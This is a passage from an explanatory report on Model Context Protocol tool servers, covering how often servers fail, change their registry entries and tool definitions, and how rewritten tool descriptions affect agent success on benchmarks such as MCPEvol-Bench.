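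The drop of 20 points in three months is probably weak evidence about the servers businesses depend on, because Smithery lists community projects as well as companies' own servers, and an abandoned project counts as much in these percentages as a server with thousands of users. More than a quarter of the servers already failed in the first week. In explaining which servers they left out of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues note that dedicated companies or institutions usually maintain the ones that require an access key.

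*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) shows how much the choice of servers matters. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and launched each once, without credentials or repairs. Only 48.8% completed the handshake, while 13.3% needed credentials and 37.5% never started. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 (66.7%) completed it. Because Afsar tried each server only once, some failures counted as permanent may have been temporary, but a team that picks an unfamiliar server from the registry can't assume that it runs.

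### Valid schemas that some applications reject

Once a server runs, its tool definitions are nearly always well formed. Afsar checked 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started and found no fatal schema errors.

In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found that the most common repair was a correction to a tool's signature, the arguments it declares. They started from 407 closed issue reports on 107 MCP servers written in Python, found a verified fix for 221, and could assign 197 of the fixes to a specific kind of repair.

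| Repair group | Share of the 197 fixes |
|---|---|
| Startup and environment | 22.3% |
| Tool execution | 16.2% |
| Tool schema and discovery | 14.7% |
| Documentation | 14.2% |
| Six smaller groups | 32.5% |

Signature corrections account for 15 of the fixes. In some, developers added a missing definition of what a list contains. In others, they replaced a "union", an argument that may have any of several types, because a host application couldn't handle it. The general standard for schemas permits both unions and lists with undefined contents, but some agent applications reject them. A server can therefore pass a check like Afsar's, work in the application its owner tested, and fail in another. These faults usually take little work to fix. The median repair in the schema and discovery group changed 77 lines across three files, and across all groups the median time from report to fix was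 about 50 hours.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), the three researchers' earlier study of the same 407 reports, assigned 28.6% of the faults to the configuration between server and host. The study also surveyed 41 practitioners. About 43% of those who answered the question had encountered a mismatch between the connection a host expected and the one the server offered, and this fault received the highest severity score. Two-thirds had encountered faults in the handling of tool responses, which arise after a tool has been found and called.

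Issue reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a call succeeds. Morrow estimates that more than 95% of tool calls succeed on GitHub's server, but this figure covers only one well-maintained server and depends on what counts as success. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) warns that many faults produce responses with a valid structure, so a monitor that looks only for crashes and explicit errors will miss them.

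Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, which reports the research that Easterbrook and Payne presented, suggests how large that gap can be. The team launched 1,470 servers from Smithery and Docker's catalogue and had GPT-4.1 write and run test calls. Of 5,983 results that carried no error flag, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536, or 59%, described an error in their text. One search tool, for example, returned only "error: job". A client that relied on the flag would have recorded all 3,536 calls as successes. Real users would see fewer errors, since the testers often lacked the logins that the tools needed.

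### Servers that interfere with each other

The same Microsoft research is mainly about agents that have several servers at once. Tool-space interference is its term for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together, through extra steps, higher costs or failed tasks. If developers add GitHub's server to Magentic-One, for example, its agents can reach GitHub through a browser, the command line or the new server. If one agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the next agent may edit the wrong version.

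Overlapping names are the simplest problem. Microsoft found that 775 tools, about 6% of the total, shared a name with another tool. Thirty-two servers had a tool called `search`, and eleven had one called `get_user`. OpenAI's kit for building agents raised an error when two names matched, while Claude Code added a prefix to tell them apart. Two servers that each worked with both applications could therefore work together in only one. Similar names, such as `web_search` and `search_web`, cause no error but can still confuse a model, although the descriptions usually help it distinguish the tools. Afsar compared names and descriptions together and found no near-duplicates between different servers, but the method detects shared words and would miss two tools that do the same thing but are described differently.

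Most servers in Microsoft's survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had over 100 each. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and suggested fewer than 20. Connecting six servers with four tools each would exceed the suggested number, even though each server is small.

Long outputs also leave less room for results from other servers' tools, because all results share the model's limited context. The median tool returned 98 tokens, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5's limit of 400,000. Another 15 returned more than 128,000, enough to fill GPT-4o's context. If the shop's agent called one of these tools before looking up an order, it might have no room left for the order. MCP includes no guidance on the length of results.

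Microsoft's counts show how common the conditions for interference were in 2025, but the team tested the servers one at a time and didn't measure how many more tasks failed when an agent was connected to several. LangChain's tests with the email assistant did find that performance declined as tools and instructions accumulated, though the models are now old and LangChain chose the tools itself. Better models and loading tools on demand have probably reduced the problem of having many tools, but they do less to help when the browser and the command line show different current branches.

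At the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), maintainers from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI called for MCP servers with a narrower scope and interfaces designed for models, instead of servers that expose existing APIs in bulk.

### One description for every model

Server owners have to write a single description that serves all models, and they don't seem to vary their tools by client either. Wang and colleagues asked servers on the new version to list their tools twice, once as a client that could relay questions to a user and once as a client that couldn't. In November, each of the 108 servers that answered both requests returned the same tool names both times.

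The wording matters more to some models than to others. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) gives the share of runs in which three small models called a tool under three descriptions of it, on tasks about graphs:

| Model | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 96% | 92% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 92% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 87% | 87% |

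An owner who tested only with Llama would find the first description slightly worse than the others. Phi-4, however, uses the tool half as often with the first description as with the second. But the second description is best or joint best for all three models, so these figures don't show that a description that suits one model is bad for another. They also count calls, and calling a tool more often isn't always better.

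The position of the tool description in the prompt also matters. When the researchers moved it into the system prompt, Qwen3-8B called the tool in every run on tasks about molecules, however they phrased the task. For Llama, the move widened the gap between the most and least effective phrasing from 22 to 52 points. MCP leaves the application's design open, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes, so the application rather than the server's owner controls this placement. The same server can therefore give different results in two applications that use the same model.

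*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tests the fit between tools and models more directly, by rewriting tool schemas to suit particular small models and then swapping the schemas between models. With schemas fitted to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.6% at choosing among similar tools, a gain of 8.1% over the original schemas. In most cases a model did best with schemas fitted to it, by only 1–3% on two kinds of task but by more on a third. Most, but not all, of the benefit of a well-chosen interface seems to carry over from one small model to another. Large models may well be less sensitive to the choice of schema.

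### Time and money saved

These experiments measure scores, not hours of work, so they don't give a value for *t*, the tuning effort in the earlier calculation. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much work the standard saves. The closest figure is second-hand, from TinyFish, which mentions that Pinterest reports saving 7,000 engineering hours a month. Without a comparison with custom connectors, it's impossible to know how much of that saving comes from MCP and how much from having agents at all.

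Some companies have measured savings from the July revision. Manufact, which hosts MCP servers, said the new development kit cut its package size by about 83% and made it 25% faster. The comparison is between new and old MCP software, so it doesn't help a team choose between MCP and its own connector.

The adoption figures show strong demand, but they don't measure the benefit. Developers may choose MCP because it saves them work, or because their customers use ChatGPT and Claude and expect a server that connects to both. To measure the work saved, someone would have to build the same connections with and without MCP and record the hours each took. The comparison would need to run for months to include repairs and retesting after later changes.

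## How often servers change what they advertise

How much retesting a team faces depends on how often its tool servers change. The official MCP registry is the easiest place to look for changes, because anyone can download its entries and their earlier versions. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, an entry gives the server's name, its package location or web address, instructions for starting it, and discovery data such as a short description. It has no field for the tool definitions that a model reads.

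The furniture shop's vendor could therefore change the shop's prompt and the registry entry independently. For example, it could tell the model to ask customers for a start date without updating the entry.

The Model Context Protocol registry keeps a good record of changes to its own entries. Owners can't edit the metadata of a published version, so they have to publish a new version even to correct a typo. The registry's guidance suggests a numbering scheme for owners who expect to republish an entry without changing the package or web address.

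### A census of the registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared successive versions of each and found that 51.1% of these servers had changed their descriptions, packages or remote endpoints (the web addresses of hosted servers).

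| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows, and the table leaves out three rarer kinds of technical change. Kraishan calls a change silent if the meaning or destination changes while every identifier stays the same. He found at least one silent change in 40.6% of the servers.

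Kraishan's method counts every rewritten registry description as a silent change, so that figure is not the share of servers that quietly changed an agent's prompt. Servers with a rewritten description make up about nine-tenths of the silent group (3,242 of roughly 3,610). These descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and fixing a spelling mistake in one counts the same as giving the server a new purpose.

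Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool declarations from the servers' source code for a separate security scan, but only from a single point in time, so they don't show how the tools had changed. Kraishan argues that the census understates how unstable servers are because it lacks tool definitions. This is true of servers whose tools change while their entries stay the same. But 40.6% could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of servers that changed an agent's prompt.

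The percentages also depend on whether they count the 12,743 servers with a single version, which had no opportunity to show a change. If these are included, 21% of all listed servers had changed and 15% had rewritten their descriptions. The higher figures, which exclude them, are probably more relevant to a team that relies on actively maintained servers, since most of those will have several versions. Even the higher figures may be slightly low, because Kraishan reports comparing 37,160 pairs of successive versions, while the totals for servers and version records imply about 51,000.

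### Servers that move to another host

The 370 servers that moved their endpoint to a different host did so 441 times in all and kept their registry names. Kraishan describes these moves as the closest observable analogue of a rug pull, a harmful change to a tool that users have come to trust, but doesn't claim that they were malicious and writes that "most are surely routine migrations". A vendor that switched cloud providers or bought its own domain name could leave the same record.

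The registry can't tell such a migration from a takeover. It checks that the publisher controls the server's name, for instance through a GitHub account, but Model Context Protocol explains that the registry doesn't verify control of the remote address.

The 4.2% is a share of all servers with several versions, including those that offer only a downloadable package and so have no endpoint to change. Only about 36% of version records list an endpoint, so the share among hosted servers is probably higher. But few hosted servers seem to change address within a single month. Of the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues drew from the registry in October 2026, 984 still listed the same address a month later. Six listed a different one, though in one case the owner had only added a parameter to the old address. Nine had disappeared from the registry, and one no longer listed a suitable endpoint.

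A new address in a registry entry redirects an agent only if something looks the name up again. Kraishan writes that an installed client's traffic reaches a different host under the same name, but this is true only after such a lookup. According to the registry's documentation, agent applications should not read the registry directly, and marketplaces are expected to copy its data, perhaps once an hour. Whether the shop's agent follows the vendor to a new host therefore depends on the marketplace and on how the client stores addresses.

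A client that has saved a server's old address will keep calling it and may stop working, which would look like an outage to the shop. Wang and colleagues found three servers from one publisher that had answered in October. By November the registry listed new addresses for them, and the old ones returned authentication errors.

### Same-day changes and security findings

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three-quarters had changed within 6.5 days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation describes, at the median, a server that had already changed the same day. But the time seems to be measured from a server's first publication, so this would apply only to someone who installed the server on the day it was published. Many of these early changes are probably corrections. For example, an owner who notices a wrong start-up command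 an hour after publishing can't edit the entry and has to publish a second version, so a business that adopts the server six months later never encounters the first.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in the security scan. If 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of the servers with silent changes would have one. Most high-severity findings concerned servers open to the network without proper authentication, and the scan detected no poisoned tool descriptions. When Kraishan checked a sample of the network findings by hand, 71% were correct.

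Kraishan warns that this is a correlation, and suggests that frequent silent changes and weak security may both come from an immature development process. Server age and size could also explain some of it, since older servers and those with more code had more findings, and the 2.96 ratio isn't adjusted for either. A server with many versions also has more chances to record a silent change. The ratio might help a team decide which servers to inspect first, but it isn't evidence that rewriting a description makes a server less secure.

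### Following the same servers for three months

Kraishan's percentages combine servers with eleven months of history and servers listed for only a few days, so they can't be converted into a monthly rate. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured a monthly rate by following groups of servers through 120 snapshots of the same registry, taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. For each server, Bharti computed a checksum of the whole entry and another of the description alone, then looked for the first snapshot in which either changed.

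| Time since the first snapshot | Any part of the entry changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for whole entries is the most reliable because it was similar in three separate groups followed over periods that didn't overlap (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day figures come mainly from servers listed early, when the registry was much smaller, and Bharti treats them as a weak trend.

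A new version number alone counts as a change to the entry, so many of the changes in the middle column may be ordinary releases that kept the same description and address. This is one reason that column can't be compared directly with Kraishan's 51.1%. The figures for changed descriptions are easier to compare. Kraishan's 15% of all listed servers, over histories of up to eleven months, is compatible with Bharti's 6.9% in 89 days.

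Bharti also shows how misleading a daily rate can be. On the median day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If every change affected a server that hadn't changed before, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358.

This is about three times the measured 11.9%. The calculation fails because the same servers keep changing. Of the servers that Bharti observed often enough to judge, 75.2% never changed their entries, and the 5% that changed most often made 61% of all the changes. A team with ten servers may find that one publishes changes every week and the other nine change nothing all summer.

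Bharti cautions against treating the 75.2% as servers with stable tools. If the shop's vendor rewrote the description of `search_orders` but left the registry entry unchanged, its server would still be in this group.

New servers changed most often. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks from their first appearance, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. (A server-day is one server observed for one day.) This fits Kraishan's finding that first changes tend to come soon after publication. The decline also suggests that a team could avoid some changes by waiting a few weeks before adopting a new server.

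Watching only the servers that have changed before misses many later changes. A server that rewrote its description in the first half of the study was 4.8 times as likely as the others to do so in the second half, but very few servers had any such history. Bharti tested a policy of rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past description changes. Among servers already listed when the ranking was made, it caught only about a fifth of those whose descriptions later changed. It also missed every server that arrived after the ranking, which made up roughly half of all the servers with changed descriptions. Bharti recommends that anyone who screens registry descriptions recheck an entry whenever its checksum changes and go through the whole catalogue periodically.

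In Bharti's data, the registry descriptions of 861 servers include a tool count. Owners raised this count 248 times and lowered it 17 times. The counts are indirect evidence, and owners may not have kept them up to date, but the changes suggest that tool lists mostly grow.

### Changes to the tools themselves

Researchers have to examine the software that contains tool definitions to see them change. Liu and colleagues did this for MCPEvol-Bench, alongside their weekly tests of hosted servers. They matched server names from several catalogues against npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that keeps old releases, and downloaded 1,461 packages with their histories. They could deploy 515 of these servers, which together had 9,273 versions (an average of 18 per server) and 6,436 distinct tools.

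By the latest version, owners had modified 32.5% of their original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. The paper's introduction describes the modified and withdrawn tools together as "deleted or replaced", so it is unclear how many of the modified tools had only new wording and how many had been rebuilt.

Servers also tended to gain tools and arguments over successive releases, and their descriptions grew longer. A team that loads every definition into the prompt would therefore see the prompt grow as it upgraded its servers, even if it never added a new one.

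In the npm packages, the most common changes were edited tool descriptions and new tools. On hosted servers, owners more often edited argument descriptions or added optional arguments. Calls that worked before these changes should still be valid afterwards. Liu and colleagues think that owners of hosted servers avoid changing whole tools so that the service keeps running. This is plausible, since users of a hosted server can't stay on an old release.

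Replacing one tool with another was among the six most common kinds of change in both places, so some of the withdrawn tools probably had successors, as GitHub's merged pull-request tools did.

Tool definitions probably change less often among all listed servers than among these 515, because an abandoned server that doesn't start has no new definitions to offer. Liu and colleagues had to leave out almost two-thirds of the packages they downloaded, in most cases presumably because the software no longer ran. Afsar had similar trouble with randomly drawn servers. This difference matters little to a business, which would choose a server that works.

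A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues don't report how long the changes took. They place each version by its position in the server's history, so the eighth of ten releases counts as 80% of the way through, whether the server reached it in two months or a year. Dividing the overall change by the average number of releases wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because a few servers may account for many of the releases, just as a few account for most of the changes in Bharti's data.

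Liu and colleagues report which kinds of change were most common among hosted servers, but not what share of those servers changed their tools. The shop would most like to know that share, because its vendor's server is hosted.

### What a team can expect

At Bharti's rates, a team with ten servers from the registry could expect about one changed entry a month and one rewritten registry description every three months. The release histories suggest that if the team keeps upgrading its servers, more than half of its original tools may eventually change or disappear. Some changes won't appear in any definition. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same requests to 59 tools over eleven weeks and found that seven began responding differently although their servers' version numbers stayed the same.

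None of these studies reports a monthly rate of change for the tool definitions on hosted servers. To measure it, researchers would have to save the `tools/list` responses of a random sample of servers every day and compare them. Bharti says work on checking live tool lists is under way. Meanwhile, a team can collect the same data for the servers it uses, since its client already receives the lists.

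Even a precise rate would not show how much each change matters. An owner might correct the punctuation in twenty descriptions without changing how any agent behaves. The shop's vendor rewrote one sentence in a tool's definition, and the agent may now ask every customer for a date. Kraishan and Bharti would have recorded no change, and a count of tool edits would have risen by one.

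## Experiments on what changed tool descriptions do to agents

To measure how editing a tool affects an agent, researchers have to run the same tasks before and after the edit and hold everything else constant. The simplest experiments rewrite only the text the model reads and leave the tool's code unchanged.

### Fuller descriptions

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) first graded the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. They took six requirements for a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, mostly tutorials, blog posts and forum discussions. Three language models scored every description from 1 to 5 on each requirement, and an average below 3 counted as a fault.

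| Fault | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Limitations missing | 89.8% |
| No guidance on when or how to use the tool | 89.3% |
| Arguments poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or unhelpful | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

The descriptions of 97.1% of the tools had at least one fault, and servers from established companies did no better than those from volunteers. PayPal's whole description of `create_invoice` was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." But the standard is strict. It requires at least three or four sentences and marks descriptions down for missing examples, even though leaving out examples made no significant difference in the researchers' later tests. The 97.1% figure therefore reflects how brief most descriptions are and does not measure how many tools agents fail to use.

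The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini write fuller descriptions for the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six subject areas. The tools themselves stayed the same. Four models worked with the new text:

| Model | Success, old text | Success, new text | Average steps, old text | Average steps, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
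| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Each step requires another request to the model, so if a server's owner published such an update, it might make a team's agent more successful but more expensive to run, without the team choosing either change.

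Hasan and colleagues also report worse performance in 16.67% of cases, or four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. Three of these declines were of a single task each. Qwen3-Coder, for example, solved four of 19 design tasks instead of five. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from solving 15 of the 55 web-search tasks to solving 10. The new descriptions may not have caused that drop, because the researchers took GLM-4.5's results with the original descriptions from an earlier publication and had since switched to a different search server.

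The same weakness affects the figure for steps, because the results with the old descriptions for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder also came from that publication. The researchers ran both versions themselves only with Qwen3-Next, using a shortened form of the new descriptions. With these, it solved 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant gain, and took about a quarter fewer steps on average. They also report that roughly three-quarters of its tasks took more steps, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in success than for the increase in steps.

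The most useful parts of a description varied by type of task. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time with only the purpose and usage guidance, compared with 57.5% with the full text. On navigation tasks, the same cut lowered its success rate from 31% to 20%. An owner who shortens a description could therefore help one customer's agent and harm another's. The finance result may be partly because the machine-written limitations included remarks that a model could do little with, such as "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability".

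### Which tool the model chooses

A description also affects whether the model uses the tool at all. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers and sorted the faults in their tool descriptions into 18 kinds. The most common were tool names shared with other tools (7,894 cases), followed by confusing descriptions of what a tool does (3,572) and incorrect explanations of arguments (3,449).

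To measure how descriptions affect the model's choices, the researchers wrote good and bad versions for ten types of server and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests for each type. The model saw several versions at once, so even a good one received only a minority of the calls.

| Quality varied | Chosen when poor | Chosen when good | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose and conditions for use | 6.2% | 17.8% | 11.6 |
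| Accuracy | 7.1% | 15.9% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 8.4% | 14.3% | 5.9 |
| Brevity | 9.1% | 10.6% | 1.5 |

A clear purpose mattered most when the user's request was vague. For detailed requests, accuracy and completeness mattered about as much.

In a more realistic test, the researchers assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance. But the researchers don't report how often it chose that server before the rewrite, so the effect of the rewrite could be smaller than 52 percentage points. The test also used a small, old model, GPT-4o mini, and replaced the tools' names with random codes, which left the model with little besides the descriptions to go by.

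Even a much weaker effect would matter to a team with overlapping tools, such as a shop that connects both an order server and a parcel carrier's server. If a clearer description led the agent to use the carrier's tool more often, customers could get worse answers, depending on what data that tool had. This experiment couldn't test that because the five servers in each group were equivalent.

### Five rounds of edits

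MCPEvol-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2026 with their survey of tool changes, tests agents on whole tasks using servers that change. Its 123 servers provide 1,272 tools and run without access keys. The language model DeepSeek-Chat generated 201 tasks for them. The average task requires about four tool calls and gives the agent 26 tools to choose from.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the servers' developers. In each round it picked one of 11 kinds of edit and applied it to the server's source code. Four kinds affect whole tools, four affect arguments, and three affect only the wording of descriptions. DeepSeek-Chat then generated test calls to check that the edited tools worked. Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of edits, and again after five. DeepSeek-Chat graded how much of each task they had completed, on a scale from 1 to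 10.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Stability-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | 5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | 4.32 |
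| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | 3.84 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | 3.20 |

The three best models scored almost the same on the original servers. Five rounds later, GPT-5.4 had lost 13.7% of its score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost 14.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had lost only 5.3%. Comparing them only on the original servers would not have revealed this difference. The loss for Opus, 0.38 points, is not much larger than the standard deviation between repeated evaluations, which was about 0.3.

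The last column is what the researchers call the Evolutionary Competency Score. For each task, they take the mean of the model's three scores and subtract their standard deviation, then average the results over all tasks. Suppose a model scores 9, 5 and 9 on one task:

mean = (9 + 5 + 9) / 3 = 7.67

standard deviation = √((1.33² + 2.67² + 1.33²) / 2) = 2.31

score = 7.67 − 2.31 = 5.36

A model that scored 7 every time would get 7, although its mean is lower. This suits a team that values predictable results, but the formula ignores the direction of a change. Scores of 5, 7 and 9 give the same result as 9, 7 and 5, so a model is penalised as much for improving as for declining. The formula can also reverse a ranking, as in the last column, where Gemma 4 ranks above GPT-5.1 even though GPT-5.1 had the higher average at every stage.

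Some agents also wasted more calls. On a separate ten-point scale for efficient planning, GPT-5.4's score fell from 5.71 to 3.87, a much larger drop than in its task score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's planning score fell only from 6.76 to 6.17.

### Which edits did the damage

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of edit on the scores of the three best models. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, adding one and adjusting the descriptions around it lowered them by 0.90, and updating a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13, while removing arguments or replacing a tool slightly raised them.

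The order of these figures is more informative than their size. When a server had undergone several edits, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them, so part of a harmful edit's effect could be attributed to a harmless one. The sizes are also hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the three models lost an average of 0.80 points over all five rounds, less than the estimate for a single added tool. The result for removals may not apply to an owner who shuts down a feature, because the instructions required Claude to move a removed tool's essential functions into another tool, which such an owner wouldn't do.

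One of the benchmark's tasks shows how a well-meant sentence in a tool description can lower an agent's score. The user wants to travel from Beijing to Shanghai and asks the agent to find morning high-speed trains and add them to a travel plan. The ticket tool accepts either a city's name or a station code as the place of departure. With the original description, the agent entered the cities, received all the trains between them and earned a perfect score. The new description of that argument added that another tool could look up the station codes. The agent then looked up codes first, searched only for trains between one station in each city and missed the rest, so its score fell to 5.

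The added remark was true, and the old call would still have worked. Liu and colleagues trace this failure to the reworded argument, although the tool had also gained an optional price filter. The shop's new sentence about start dates has a similar effect, because it suggests an extra step to an agent that was doing well without it.

The price filter caused a separate failure in a similar task, a trip from Hangzhou to Beijing. Leaving out both new arguments would have worked, but GPT-5.4 set the minimum and maximum price to zero. The server found no trains at that price, and the score dropped from 10 to 4.

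A third example is less convincing. After an edit to the description of a tool that fetches web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added two settings to a search address and the fetch failed. It then gave a user who had asked for the latest research papers a list from 2023. The new description mentions neither setting, and one run of each version can't rule out that the agent would have made the same mistake with the old wording.

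Across the benchmark, planning errors and reasoning errors both rose by about 35%. Planning errors include skipping a necessary step or stopping too early, and reasoning errors include misreading a tool's output. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool didn't rise significantly. A team that monitored only rejected calls would therefore have seen little sign of the decline.

### How far the edits explain the decline

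The design of the benchmark probably explains some of the drop in scores after the edits. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks for the original servers, and Liu and colleagues discarded those that it didn't rate as solvable with the original tools. They also had an agent attempt the remaining tasks as a check. Tasks selected to suit one set of tools are likely to suit any other set less well, so even neutral edits could lower the average. A fairer test would also include tasks written for the edited servers and tried on the originals. Task selection can't easily explain the whole drop, though, because Gemma 4 and GPT-4o started with similar scores on the same tasks and only GPT-4o declined.

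The edits may also be larger than those made in ordinary maintenance. In the prompt for choosing them, the researchers asked for "maximum functional/contextual changes" within the server's purpose. To check whether the edits were realistic, they compared the code changes with those in real updates. On two of three similarity measures, the simulated edits resembled real updates slightly more than real updates resembled each other. This suggests the code changes were realistic, but similar code changes can come with very different text for the model to read.

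Human experts ranked the results from the three stages in roughly the same order as the grader, DeepSeek-Chat, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the model under test. But the grading instructions conflict. Under one passage, a redundant call shouldn't lower the task score, while another gives no credit for a requirement that the agent met with one redundant call. Part of the fall in task scores may therefore reflect redundant calls rather than worse answers.

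Liu and colleagues also tested real releases, using 50 older versions of servers and 86 tasks:

| Model | Current versions | Older versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

They take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same decline. But the older versions score lower here, so an agent that moved from the old release to the current one would have improved. The owners may have made their tools better, or the tasks may rely on features that the older versions lack. Either way, the result shows that agents do worse when tasks and tools don't match, not that updates make them worse.

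The agents had also never used the earlier version of a server. Each began every task by reading the current definitions and had no instructions based on the old ones. The shop's agent does have such instructions, and if a vendor's update contradicts them, the harm could be greater than any the benchmark measured.

### Memory, planning and reflection

The researchers also tested ways to help GPT-5.4 on the servers with five rounds of edits. A memory of earlier work raised its task score from 6.24 to 6.71. Reflection, in which the agent reviews its own attempts, raised it to 6.60, and a separate planning stage raised it to 6.52. Memory also raised its planning score from 3.87 to 5.04.

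Adding memory recovered nearly half of the 0.99 points that GPT-5.4 had lost. The gains from these additions show that a better-built agent does better work on the edited servers, but not that it copes better with change. The additions might have helped just as much on the original servers, where the researchers don't report testing them.

### Newer tests

The best models in MCPEvol-Bench date from early 2026 and have since had stronger successors, which may or may not cope better. Claude Opus 4.6 held up much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the same starting score, but the weakest models in the table barely declined, and the benchmark shows no simple link between ability and stability.

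In October, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found much smaller effects from wording. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 300 dialogues that each called for one tool:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Description with outdated examples or marketing language | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Arguments renamed or reordered | 76.7% | 76.0% |
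| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% |

GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points on a different set of tasks, with heavier changes and three added tools.

As in MCPEvol-Bench, adding a tool did the most harm. The results suggest that changing a description does much less, but the dialogues gave it little opportunity to do more. Before the researchers added a second tool, the model had only one to choose from, so no wording could have led it to the wrong one. An agent in MCPEvol-Bench has about 26 tools and several steps in which it can make mistakes.

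The effect of new wording probably also depends on whether it changes what the agent knows. *Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026) tested three agents that write short programs to call their tools, working from a summary of each tool. For two of them, the information in these summaries about what a tool returns changed results by up to 40 points. An agent has to write its program before seeing any output, so without that information it has to guess. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' edits kept the necessary facts in the prompt, and their model coped. A tool's owner could therefore do far more harm by deleting a sentence about return values than by rewording it.

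Training can make an agent more dependent on a particular set of tools. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household chores in a text-based simulation. They then merged the 13 tools into five, with an extra argument to select the action, much as GitHub did with its pull-request tools. Agents trained with one-line tool descriptions had performed well on the original tools but did far worse after the merger. Agents trained with more informative prompts adapted better. The most informative prompts also listed the tools available at each step, so the improvement can't be attributed to fuller descriptions alone. If a team trains its own model on a vendor's tools, a merger could be much more disruptive than the tests on general-purpose models suggest.

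Failures were also more visible in the newer work than in MCPEvol-Bench. In their main run on the dialogues, Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted 22 tasks that the model had solved before the changes and failed afterwards. In 20 of them, it produced an invalid or incomplete call, which software can detect by comparing the call with the tool's schema. That check would not have caught the search for trains between two stations, because the call was valid and the server returned real trains.

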